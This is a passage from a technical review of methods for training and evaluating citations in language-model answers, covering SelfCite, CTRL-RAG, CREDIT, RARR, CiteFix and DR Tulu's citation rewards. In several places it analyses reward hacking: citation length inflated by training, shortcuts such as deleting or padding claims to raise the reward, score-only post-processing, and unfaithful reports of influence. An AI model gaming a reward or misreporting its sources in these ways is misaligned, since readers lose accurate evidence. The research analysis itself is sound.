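Without balancing, the model did worse than with no training. Best-of-10 had made citations 12% longer, but training on the unbalanced pairs made them 83% longer. A small bias in the selected examples can therefore become a large one in the trained model. Balancing equalises length, but its random additions also give the model extra examples of bad citations to avoid, and the test doesn't separate these two effects.

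Even with balancing, the problem returned when the researchers used more data:

| Training pairs | HotpotQA F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| 2,000 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 4,000 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| 8,000 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

At 8,000 pairs, almost all of the gain was gone and citations were more than twice as long as at the start. The paper's explanation is that the pairs come from the model before training, and without a frozen copy to limit how far it changes, the model drifts away from them and overfits their biases. This fits a further experiment, in which the researchers trained on 2,000 pairs, had the updated model write 2,000 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds. The scores kept rising, although most of the gain came in the first round.

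The rejected answers also have to contain realistic mistakes. In one experiment, the program made them by shifting correct citations 3 to 10 sentences up or down, which requires no reward. F1 on HotpotQA fell to about 42, below the untrained model's 64.1. Chuang and colleagues suggest that random shifts don't resemble the errors the model makes. APO's deliberately damaged sentences were also artificial, but they did help, so the kind of artificial error seems to matter a lot.

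Training the model only to imitate the best-of-10 answers gave an F1 of 68.4, compared with 71.5 for SimPO, which also uses the rejected answers. As with START and APO, training on rejected answers as well as good ones improved the results.

### Use and support

SelfCite's reward measures which text the model uses, but GPT-4o scored the results by checking whether the cited sentences support the statements. GPT-4o had no part in the reward, so this evaluation avoids the circularity of training and testing with TRUE. The results are good evidence that choosing citations by what the model uses also improves how well they support its statements. They don't test faithfulness directly, which would require checking, on new questions, whether the trained model's citations match what influenced its statements.

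The same mismatch complicates the comparison with ContextCite, which scored 68.9 on the benchmark using 256 deletions. If ContextCite correctly identifies a sentence that the model misread, GPT-4o marks the citation as wrong. ContextCite also used an ordinary Llama model, while SelfCite started from one that already scored 73.8.

There are reasons to doubt that the reward would eliminate unfaithful citations. One is that the reward varies little between citations when the model already knows the answer. Suppose a statement has a log-probability of −2 with the document and −3 without it. Citing everything then earns 1, citing nothing earns −1, and most other citations fall in between. These differences are small enough that noise can determine which citation scores highest, but the program still attaches one. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that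 the model's knowledge masks the document's contribution in this way across existing attribution methods, and ContextCite's scores were among the two most affected. A low score is correct in a sense, since the model didn't need the document. But SelfCite only ranks citations against each other, so it never teaches the model to say that a statement came from memory.

The planted-word test by Wallat and colleagues would be another hard case. If "Carl Weathers" appears in both a film article and an altered passage about Nixon, the model may be able to copy the name from either. As with the repeated fact above, citing both could then earn the highest reward.

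The reward depends on the exact wording of the statement. A passage can make a phrase more likely because it contains the same phrase, even if the model took the claim from somewhere else.

### CTRL-RAG: rewarding answers that depend on a document

Chuang and colleagues expected on-policy methods, in which the model learns from answers it has just written, to improve on SimPO's fixed pairs. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, trained Qwen3 models this way with GRPO and a similar reward, though they scored the whole answer instead of its citations. Their program deletes each known supporting document in turn and finds the one whose removal hurts the answer most:

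contribution = log p(answer | all documents) − log p(answer | all documents except the most important one)

SelfCite compares different citations for one fixed statement, so the length of the statement can't affect the choice. In CTRL-RAG the answers differ, and a model could increase the total contribution by copying more text from the documents. Tan and colleagues therefore divide the contribution by the square root of the number of tokens, and set it to zero if it is below a threshold. An answer of 100 tokens with a contribution of 30 gets a reward of 30/10 = 3. If the model pads it to 400 tokens, the contribution has to exceed 60 for the reward to rise.

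An answer can depend heavily on a document and still be wrong, either because the document is wrong or because the model misread it. In the main version, the program rescales the contributions within each group of answers to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies each by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is not. A correct answer can therefore earn 0, the same as a wrong one, if its contribution is the lowest in its group. The reward thus discourages the model from answering from memory, even when its memory is right.

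Models trained with the contribution reward scored more than three points higher than those trained with conventional rewards on PRGB, a benchmark that replaces facts with placeholders so that a model can't answer from memory. This is fairly direct evidence that the contribution reward made models use their documents more, but PRGB measures whether answers are accurate, not whether citations point to the right document. The method also requires knowing the supporting documents in advance, either from people or from a dataset.

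A reward for using documents could lead a model to cite them indiscriminately. *LongR* (2026) tested for this by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text. Its model, trained with rewards for consulting the document, cited irrelevant text about as often as a model rewarded only for its final answers. The test is easy, though, because there is only one correct place to cite.

*CARE-3D* (2026) applies a removal reward to agents that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes. It replaces the evidence from one request with a placeholder and measures the change in the probability of the known correct answer. The change shows whether the evidence was useful for reaching that answer, but not whether the model relied on it for the answer it gave.

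### Edited sources

Developers can also edit a source instead of removing it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses edits to test an agent that cites its evidence. In one case, the agent answered that a museum's founder was born in Bellhaven. After the researchers deleted the passage about her birthplace, it replied that the evidence included the founder's name but not where she was born. The researchers present this as a single illustration, and they did not use the edits in training.

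*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) did train on edits. The agents judged a claim partly by the labels on its sources, so the researchers swapped labels in the training examples and used GRPO. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced the reliance on labels without lowering accuracy, and it worked better than changing the reward. Counterfactual documents may therefore be as useful for building training data as for calculating rewards.

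### CREDIT: training a model to report what it relied on

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested directly whether a model's answer depends on the information it was given. In their method, CREDIT, a model ends each answer with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". Suppose a retrieved passage gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney". A program removes the passage and asks the same question four more times. If at most one of the new answers is "Sydney", the passage counts as influential. If at least three are, the passage counts as not influential. The program discards cases with exactly two. It then rewrites only the last line of the original response to match the result, and the model trains on the corrected response.

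Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model mentions information that influenced its answer and how often it leaves out information that didn't. Guessing gives 0.50, and so does always or never mentioning the information. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on questions where a user suggested an answer. Most of them rarely mentioned the suggestion when it influenced their answer. GPT-5 mini mentioned it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had no influence.

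CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. A version trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. Reinforcement learning also stayed at chance, but that version left out parts of the method it was based on. A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores 0.76 to 0.89, a range that includes CREDIT's 0.86. But the rule can't distinguish a model that followed the suggestion from one that would have given the same answer anyway, and CREDIT does this better than chance.

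Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of other kinds of information, such as retrieved passages. Training on four kinds together improved its reporting on all four, and the improvement partly carried over to new kinds. The questions have short answers and usually come with one piece of information, so the results don't show whether the method would work for a long report with a citation on every sentence.

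A model that follows CREDIT's rule also omits some useful citations. If the passage correctly gives Canberra and the model would have answered "Canberra" anyway, the last line should read "none", and a reader who wants to check the answer gets no source. A system could instead cite the passage as support and state separately that the answer didn't depend on it.

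## RARR and its successors: adding citations after the answer is written

If a citation only has to give the reader something to check, a system can look for the source after the model has finished writing, which researchers call *post-hoc attribution*. This works with any model, including one that answers from memory. *RARR*, the 2022 system behind the AutoAIS score, also corrects the text where the sources disagree with it.

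### One false sentence, step by step

One of the worked examples in RARR's prompts is a short passage about the nasal cycle, in which airflow alternates between the nostrils. It contains the false sentence "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes." RARR processes the passage in five steps, mostly by prompting Google's language model PaLM:

1. *Generate questions.* PaLM writes search questions about everything in the passage that needs checking, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?"
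2. *Retrieve.* Google Search returns five pages per question. A relevance model ranks every stretch of four sentences on those pages, and the program keeps the best one. Here it is an extract that gives the average as about two hours, based on a 2016 study.
3. *Check agreement.* PaLM writes down the answer that the passage implies (45 minutes) and the answer that the evidence implies (two hours), and concludes that they disagree.
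4. *Edit.* PaLM picks out the wrong words and changes them to "2 hours". The program rejects very large edits.
5. *Report the evidence.* The program attaches up to five extracts that together best cover the questions.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat for each question. Without the agreement check, PaLM made changes that the evidence didn't justify. One passage stated that ocean currents had carried a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved page described ships' ballast water as a common route for invasive species in general, and PaLM replaced the currents with ballast water.

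Searching with questions also helps RARR find evidence that contradicts the passage. When the researchers instead used the passage's own sentences as queries, a claim that California produces the most peaches led to an article repeating it. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina. AGREE's search loop is also prone to finding articles that repeat the claim being checked.

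### Attribution and preservation

*RARR* evaluates an edit with two measures. *Attribution* is the share of sentences in the revised text that the attached evidence fully supports, as judged by people under the AIS standard. *Preservation* measures how much of the original text survives:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance / length of the original, 0)

Intent is 1 if annotators find that the revision fully keeps the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. The edit distance is the number of single-character changes. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" in a 170-character passage takes seven changes, so preservation is about 0.96 if intent is 1.

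Attribution and preservation conflict because the easiest way to raise attribution is to delete the original text. An editor that replaced an answer with a retrieved document would get perfect attribution, since the document supports itself, but a preservation score of 0. EFEC, an earlier editor fine-tuned on Wikipedia, made a milder version of this mistake on a passage about an Indian pay commission. The passage named the commission's chairman and wrongly dated its report to 2016. EFEC cut it to one sentence about the year the commission was created. That sentence was fully supported but left out the chairman and the report. RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept the rest.

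Each cell in the next table lists attribution before editing, attribution after editing, and preservation, in that order. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, has its own search-and-revise step. Its starting figures differ because it finds its own evidence.

| Text to correct | EFEC | LaMDA | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4 → 48.3; 10.4 | 18.3 → 30.4; 21.1 | 35.4 → 43.4; 83.1 |
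| PaLM's reasoning on yes-or-no questions | 24.5 → 51.7; 3.8 | 15.8 → 27.0; 33.7 | 24.5 → 31.5; 84.6 |
| LaMDA's replies in conversation | 13.2 → 48.7; 23.7 | 16.0 → 27.1; 12.0 | 13.2 → 28.3; 78.1 |

RARR kept far more of the text, but in every set more than half of the sentences still lacked full support. EFEC did better on attribution alone, although it wasn't designed to preserve whole passages. When the researchers edited 30 passages by hand until every sentence had support, the preservation score was still 88%, so attribution and preservation conflict less than they appear to from these figures.

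RARR made some bad edits too. It changed a television series' original network from NBC to MeTV because it had found a page about reruns. In another passage, it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. It also tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, and some of those are false.

### PURR: learning to undo inserted errors

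RARR is slow because it calls a 540-billion-parameter model several times for each passage. *PURR* (2023) replaces those calls with a small model trained as an editor. Such training normally requires pairs of faulty and corrected texts, which are scarce, so PURR creates them by having a large language model insert errors into text that the evidence supports. The editor then learns to restore the original text using the evidence. In the nasal example, the large model would change "2 hours" to "45 minutes", and the editor would learn to change it back.

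The method needs no human labels and can produce training examples in any subject area. *PURR* reports better attribution and much faster editing than earlier fine-tuned and prompted editing methods. But the large model chooses which errors to insert, so the editor may be weaker on mistakes that models make naturally. APO's deliberately damaged sentences had the same limitation.

### A good answer with incomplete citations

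RARR and PURR assume that the text itself may need correcting, but sometimes only the citations do. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, distinguish *response failure*, where no combination of the documents supports the answer, from *citation failure*, where the answer is valid but the citations are incomplete. Suppose someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. Giving this date but citing only the second document is a citation failure.

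Their benchmark, CiteControl, uses four datasets for which the correct answers and the necessary documents are already known, so no classifier has to judge support. Each question comes with 20 documents. The researchers score citations only when the answer is correct, and measure how many of the necessary documents the model cites. This changes the results a good deal. On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, Qwen3-8B cited 55.4% of the necessary documents over all its answers, but 68.8% when its answer was correct. (It answered only 30% of the questions correctly, and those were probably the easier ones.)

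When one document was enough, all the models with at least 3 billion parameters found it more than 95% of the time. But the largest model, Qwen3-32B, found only 73.8% of the necessary documents on MuSiQue and 74.6% on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news articles. The models usually cited the document that contains the answer word for word and missed the ones earlier in the chain, such as the one naming Kinshasa.

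The remedy, Citention, scores each document in three ways and adds up the scores with learned weights:

- the probability the model gave to citing the document
- the attention that the answer's words pay to the document inside the model
- the document's match with the question and answer according to two search programs

| Llama-3.1-8B, share of necessary documents found | SQuAD | BoolQ | MuSiQue | NeoQA | Average |
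|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own citations | 97.1 | 99.5 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 78.7 |
| One search program alone (Dragon) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.8 | 68.1 | 85.0 |
| All methods combined | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.9 | 86.3 | 91.8 |

The search programs help because they also use the words of the question, which often point to the earlier documents. But the measure doesn't penalize wrong citations, and it allows one more document than necessary. The added methods always cite as many documents as allowed, while the model may cite fewer, so part of the gain could come from citing more documents.

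Citention doesn't retrain the language model or have it generate more text, but it needs labelled examples to set the weights. In practice it also needs an extra pass through the model, because fast implementations of attention don't expose the values. The weights carried over only partly to two new datasets of longer documents. On these, the combination raised the share of supported statements from 47.4% to 69.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but a single attention method reached 71.7%.

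### CiteFix and other correctors

In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) found the same split in a commercial question-answering system at Amazon. In one model's answers, about 80% of the facts that the cited source didn't support were in another retrieved document, and the other 20% weren't in any retrieved document.

CiteFix changes an answer's citations without changing its text. It splits the answer into facts at the citation markers and compares each fact with every retrieved document. If a fact had two citations, CiteFix replaces them with the two best-matching documents. The researchers tested several matching methods and had people audit the results. An answer passed if it scored at least 0.8 on all five measures of relevance, correctness and completeness and contained at most one invented fact.

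| Matching method | Change in answers that pass | Change in facts correctly cited | Seconds per fact (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.7% | +12.0% | 0.014 |
| Shared words, plus the document's relevance to the question | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 |
| Similarity of word meanings (BERTScore) | +2.6% | +3.2% | 0.389 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the company's documents | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 |
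| A language model picks the document | +1.9% | +7.0% | 1.586 |

All the changes are relative to the uncorrected system. Switching to a model that costs 12 times as much gained only 7.8%, so a simple word count was better value. The audit covered 50 questions, and a 15% gain amounts to at most seven questions, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain. CiteFix also keeps the number of citations fixed, so an invented fact still gets a citation and a claim that needs a second source doesn't get another.

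To remove invented facts, *VeriCite* drafts a cited answer, checks each statement against the retrieved passages, and deletes those without support. Other tools check the sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes SemanticCite, which reads the full text of a cited source and sorts citations into four grades of support with 84% weighted accuracy. SemanticCite can't help when the web address is invented. The paper's own tool, urlhealth, looks for invented addresses by testing each one and searching the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

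Some post-processing improves only the automatic evaluation score. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles, then repairs malformed citation markers and replaces file names with web addresses, because the scorer would otherwise ignore those citations. According to the paper, this step doesn't check whether the evidence supports the sentence.

Researchers can also intervene while the model is writing. Van Dort and Heuss amplified the model's internal citation-promoting components by a factor of 1.2, which restored more than 90% of missing citations in one test with almost no effect on the answers. Damping other components removed 9 of 13 wrong citations. A working system would first have to detect whether the model was about to omit a citation or add a wrong one.

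### Citing during writing or afterwards

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets and concluded that citing afterwards covers more of the expected sources, while citing during writing is more precise but slower. The advanced methods they compared showed this trade-off between precision and coverage on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, where the method that cites during writing had 100% precision and 27% coverage, and the one that cites afterwards had 83% and 74%. On ALCE, though, citing afterwards had higher precision and coverage, and took 6 seconds instead of 17.

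Those two methods differ in much more than timing. The paper's simpler retrieval methods make a closer comparison:

| Dataset | During writing: precision / coverage / seconds | Afterwards: precision / coverage / seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 42.2 / 34.0 / 6.5 | 44.1 / 62.0 / 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.3 / 57.7 / 5.5 | 9.8 / 78.0 / 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 26.8 / 80.2 / 4.1 | 26.9 / 81.4 / 10.1 |
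| FEVER (fact-checking) | 78.1 / 70.2 / 3.0 | 71.7 / 75.4 / 2.8 |

Here citing afterwards gives higher coverage on every dataset, though only slightly on REASONS. Citing during writing is more precise on two datasets and usually faster. The coverage figures warrant some caution because the paper defines coverage and recall almost identically but reports very different values for them. The paper also doesn't explain why a method that cites afterwards without retrieval scored 100% precision on ALCE, far above every method with retrieval.

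Keeping the text fixed gives a cleaner test of adding citations afterward. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) stripped the citations from finished answers and added new ones based on word overlap. This helped models that had cited badly but lowered recall and precision for those that had cited well. A better matcher can improve these results. PropCite, a lightweight tool from *AGRaME* (2024), improved on the citations of 4- and 7-billion-parameter models, and even on those of Self-RAG, which was trained specifically for the task.

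Adding citations afterwards can also leave much of an answer uncited. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) measured citation coverage of 43.4% and 15.0% for two systems that do this, one built on GPT-4 and the other Google's Gemini. A model that writes freely first may make claims that no available source supports, which a matcher can't fix.

### What post-hoc systems contribute to training

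Post-hoc methods produce much of the data described earlier. AGREE's classifier and LongCite's pipeline both attach citations to finished answers, and a model then learns to write the cited answers in one pass. PURR trains an editor on pairs of sound and corrupted text, which could also serve as preference pairs. CiteFix makes examples for its fine-tuned matcher by taking two similar documents and asking a language model for a fact that appears in only one of them. The examples get harder as the documents get more alike. They could also train a citation rater.

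Methods that add citations afterward are also useful baselines. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) compares its own editor, FIDES, with RARR. A fair test of a model trained to cite is to remove its citations and replace them using a matcher that needs little compute. If the matcher does as well, the training did little to improve the model's choice of sources, though it may still have taught the model to make fewer unsupported claims. PropCite's result suggests that Self-RAG would have failed this test.

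The main objection to all these systems is that a source found afterwards can't show what the model relied on. When RARR leaves a sentence unchanged, the model wrote it without seeing the evidence, so the citation is a post-rationalization by design. The problem is subtler in CiteFix, which Maheshwari and colleagues say aims to cite the document from which the model generated the fact. Word overlap can only identify a document that contains the fact.

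Buchmann and Gurevych think a citation should support a claim, not record what influenced the model to write it. A reader who opens the evidence for the two-hour nasal cycle can verify the claim, however the model came to write it. The objection also doesn't apply to RARR's corrections, because the wording "2 hours" comes only from the retrieved article. But the reader still has to judge the source, since the out-of-date article about peaches would have supported an answer naming the wrong state.

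## DR Tulu: citation rewards for long research reports

A deep research agent might be asked how well heat pumps work in cold countries. It searches the web, reads the results, searches again for whatever is missing, and writes a report of perhaps 2,000 words with dozens of citations. Such a report is harder to reward than a short answer. Two good reports on the same question can draw on different studies, so there is no reference text to compare them with, and the question rarely states everything a reader would want to know. Earlier open agents mostly trained on questions with a short known answer (the next section covers citation rewards for such questions), and the ones that *DR Tulu* uses for comparison don't cite sources.

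Shao, Asai and colleagues trained DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model, directly on long reports. It has tools to search Google, read web pages and search scientific papers. For each citation, it marks the exact words covered and gives the identifier of a retrieved snippet, so readers don't have to look through a whole page for the evidence.

### Fine-tuning, then comparison within a group

The model started as Qwen3-8B. For supervised fine-tuning, GPT-5 answered questions with the same tools, and Shao and colleagues kept about 16,000 of the attempts, each with its reasoning, searches and answer. About 10,000 of these were long reports, including 1,000 from an older system, Ai2 ScholarQA, that they converted into the new format. The rest were short factual answers. The filters removed GPT-5 attempts that had malformed tool calls or citations, as well as short answers that were wrong, but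 they didn't test whether the citations in the long reports supported the claims.

Reinforcement learning then used about 9,000 questions that call for long reports. For each question the model makes eight complete attempts, or rollouts, and GRPO compares their rewards. In its usual form, the advantage of rollout *i* is

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four rollouts earn rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the mean is 0.55, the standard deviation is about 0.11, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the last two reports more likely and the first two less likely. The calculation skips text returned by the search tools, since the model didn't write it. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

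The main run took 4,000 training steps over 70 days, mostly because the search services limited how many requests the model could make.

### Rubrics that change during training

Most of the reward comes from a rubric. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the program combines the scores using the criteria's weights:

rubric score = Σ (weight × score) / Σ (positive weights)

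Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model writes the first criteria from the results. The criteria can be specific, such as requiring the report to mention two particular studies. By one count, 56% of these criteria stated a definite fact, compared with 22% of those a model wrote without search results.

During training, GPT-4.1 reads all eight rollouts for a question, including their search results, and writes a few more criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones. The program then deletes any of these newer criteria on which all eight reports got the same score, and keeps the five with the widest spread of scores. It does this because, in GRPO, a criterion that every report meets has no effect on the advantages.

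Some of the new criteria are negative and describe faults for which an answer should lose points. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model that raises its citation precision by pasting retrieved text word for word, which a negative criterion could penalise. They don't report how much the model copied, with or without such criteria, but they do demonstrate negative criteria on a different fault. They trained a model without search tools on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, and some of its answers consisted of Python code. After negative criteria against irrelevant code appeared, the model wrote less of it than a model trained with a fixed criterion.

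The method works only while the rollouts differ. GPT-4.1 can detect and penalise a report that copies its sources if it is the only one of the eight to do so. But if all eight copy to the same degree, a criterion against copying gives them all the same score, and the program deletes the criterion.

### The claim-level citation reward

Smaller rewards cover the format, the number of searches and the citations. The citation reward takes five steps:

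1. A program splits the report into claims and lists the identifiers that each claim cites.
2. It calculates the share of all cited identifiers that belong to a snippet the model actually retrieved.
3. The judge rates how well the cited snippets, joined together, support each cited claim. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, and the claim scores 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. This is the claim's recall.
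4. The judge also decides whether the joined snippets are relevant to the claim, which gives a precision of 1 or 0. A claim without a citation gets 1.
5. The program calculates an F1 for each claim and averages them over the report.

The final formula is

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of identifiers that exist

Suppose the report on heat pumps contains four claims:

| Claim | Cited snippets | Recall | Precision | F1 |
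|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pumps in field trials gave three units of heat per unit of electricity | S1, which confirms it, and S4, which is about solar panels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They lose half their efficiency at −20 °C | S2, which confirms a loss but gives no figure, and S9, which doesn't exist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Norway has the most heat pumps per household in Europe | None, but the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
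| Cost is also worth considering | None, and the claim needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average F1 is 0.67. Three of the four identifiers exist, which gives 0.75, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70.

This reward avoids two faults of ALCE's measures by giving credit for partial support and not requiring a citation for every sentence. It is also more lenient. The snippet about solar panels doesn't lower the score here, because the judge receives it joined to S1, whereas ALCE would count it as irrelevant. A report still earns 0.4 if every claim has a real but useless citation.

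The easiest way for the model to raise its reward is sometimes one a reader wouldn't want. Finding a snippet that fully supports the claim about Norway would raise the reward to 0.87. Deleting the claim would take less work and raise it to 0.83. Adding four more sentences like the one about cost would raise it to 0.80. The rubric discourages the last two shortcuts to some extent, since a report loses points there for leaving out important facts.

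In a real report, each claim also has little effect on the citation reward. With 40 claims, fully supporting one previously unsupported claim adds only 0.015, and GRPO then spreads the credit over the whole report.

### Gains in citation precision and recall

Shao and colleagues tested the model on four benchmarks: HealthBench (medical questions), ResearchQA (academic questions), *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) and ScholarQA-CSv2. Only the reported score for ScholarQA-CSv2 includes citation precision and recall. This benchmark has 100 questions about the scientific literature, and its overall score averages four measures: coverage of the benchmark's rubric, answer precision (which falls if a report includes irrelevant material), citation precision and citation recall. The rows for steps 1,000 and 1,900 come from Zhu and colleagues, who compared these checkpoints with their own model.

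| Model | Rubric coverage | Answer precision | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the search tools | 42.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 81.4 | 91.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 72.3 |
| Step 1,000 of reinforcement learning | 84.8 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Step 1,900 | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| Step 4,000 (final model) | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 88.3 |

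Reinforcement learning raised the overall score by 16 points, and citation precision and recall accounted for about 11 of them. GPT-4.1-mini graded answers during training and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded them on the benchmark, so the gain didn't simply come from training against the benchmark's own judge.

The final model also did better than OpenAI's Deep Research, which had a citation precision of 77.4 and a recall of 43.1, and GPT-5 with search, at 67.8 and 45.6. Part of that lead may come from the form of the citations. DR Tulu supplies the exact snippet, while the commercial systems cite whole web pages, whose text the researchers had to download before the judge could read it. The current version of Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs a fixed sequence of steps with Claude Sonnet, had the best citations, with a precision of 92.4 and a recall of 81.2, but at $1.30 per question it costs several hundred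 times as much as DR Tulu.

A report can have a high share of supported citations and still leave its main argument uncited. The paper prints a report by DR Tulu on how a mutation in a calcium-channel gene causes disease. The model often makes its point without a citation, then adds a cited sentence that only restates a source. For example, it recommends a particular laboratory experiment, then cites a catalogue of gene variants for the statement that such variants need functional studies. The citation may well be correct, but it doesn't support the choice of experiment. The medical test this example comes from measures evidence support by checking only the words inside the citation marks.

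### Did the citation reward cause the gain?

Shao and colleagues tested this by branching the training at step 650. One copy of the model continued with the citation reward and the other without it, and both stopped at step 1,300.

| Steps 650 to 1,300 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-CSv2 | *DeepResearch Bench* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
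| Without it | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

DR Tulu concludes that the rubric, not the citation reward, produced most of the gains. The experiment shows that the citation reward added little to the overall scores during those 650 steps. But both copies had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, so the comparison can't show how the model would have performed had it never been trained with it. The paper also reports only overall scores for the two copies. On ScholarQA-CSv2, a two-point loss in both citation measures could be canceled out by a two-point gain in the other two.

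GRPO may explain the small difference. If the model has learned to cite about equally well in all eight rollouts, the citation reward no longer affects which reports score higher than others, so switching it off changes little at first. The model may still have learned a great deal from the reward earlier in training.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that it did. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps with each of three kinds of fixed rubric. The citation reward was apparently on throughout, since their ablations dropped it only after step 650. The score on ScholarQA-CSv2 rose by 7 to 10 points with every rubric, even a generic one used for all questions, while the average of the other three benchmarks fell slightly each time. ScholarQA-CSv2 is the only one of the four that grades citations separately, and it was the only one that clearly improved,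 as one would expect if the citation reward caused much of the gain. The evidence is indirect, though, because all the training questions in these runs were scientific and so resembled those in ScholarQA-CSv2.

In the main run, the researchers switched the citation reward off after step 650 because it had levelled off and slowed training badly. (With 256 reports per step, 40 claims per report and two judgements per claim, each step needed about 20,000 calls to the judge.) They switched it back on from step 3,350 to the end because citation performance had dropped. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, while the reward was off, citation precision fell by 2.0 points and recall by 2.4, while rubric coverage rose by 4.8. By the end of training, precision had recovered, but recall was still 4.5 points below its value at step 1,000. Some of this could be noise, since there were only 100 questions, and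 a report that covers more ground also has more claims to support. Still, the simplest reading is that the model learned to cite early, largely from the citation reward, and slowly lost some of that skill when only the rubric counted. Testing this would take a run that never used the citation reward, with citation precision and recall reported separately.

### Training reward against benchmark scores

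A higher training reward doesn't always mean a better model. When Shao and colleagues started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning it first, the model earned a higher training reward than the fine-tuned one but did far worse on the benchmarks. It also made many more tool calls. Within a single run, though, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together.

They suggest several causes. The benchmarks use other rubrics, some of them written by experts, and other judges, so the model may have learned to write what GPT-4.1-mini in particular scores highly. A weak starting model could make this worse, because if all eight of its reports are poor, the judge may rank them by superficial features, and GRPO rewards whichever report ranks highest.

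The judge doesn't have to be a strong model. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the rubrics and judged the reports and citations, the trained model scored 85.3 on ScholarQA-CSv2 after 1,000 steps, compared with 85.8 with the GPT judges. Most of the improvement therefore can't have come from copying a more capable model's judgement, although the fine-tuning data still came from GPT-5.

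### DeepRubric: choosing the evidence before the question

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, but gathered evidence before writing the question and rubric. A language model splits a topic into smaller and smaller questions, keeping only those for which a search finds evidence, to form a tree of about 55 nodes. Another step picks about five of the tree's end points and writes a research question and a rubric from them, so the rubric covers only what the sources contain. A second model then checks and usually revises each pair. This left 9,064 pairs for training.

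To test the rubrics directly, the researchers changed three to five facts, such as a name or a date, in each of 750 reports. A rubric should score the original report higher than the altered one. Rubrics from the evidence trees failed to do so in 6% of cases, compared with 13% for rubrics written for the same questions after an ordinary search. A single wrong fact would presumably be harder to catch.

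DeepRubric's citation reward has the same outer formula as DR Tulu's, with 0.6 for the average F1 and 0.4 for format. The format part is more elaborate:

format = share of identifiers that exist × share of cited claims that aren't trivially short × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count)

"Spread" measures how evenly the citations are distributed over the report, and "count" rises until the report cites six different snippets. These terms discourage a model from earning the reward with one safe citation or cited fragments of a few words. They also give a small reward for extra citations, even unnecessary ones.

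The judge's instructions are also lenient. A claim counts as fully supported if the snippet supports "most information in the statement", so a claim with one wrong number could get full marks. The instructions describe the matching parts as almost identical, so a judge that takes this description literally will favour copied text.

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Citation precision | Citation recall | ScholarQA-CSv2 overall |
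|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric after fine-tuning | none | 83.9 | 61.4 | 79.5 |
| DeepRubric | 140 steps, about 750 GPU-hours | 91.5 | 72.2 | 86.0 |
| DR Tulu | 1,900 steps, about 9,700 GPU-hours | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |

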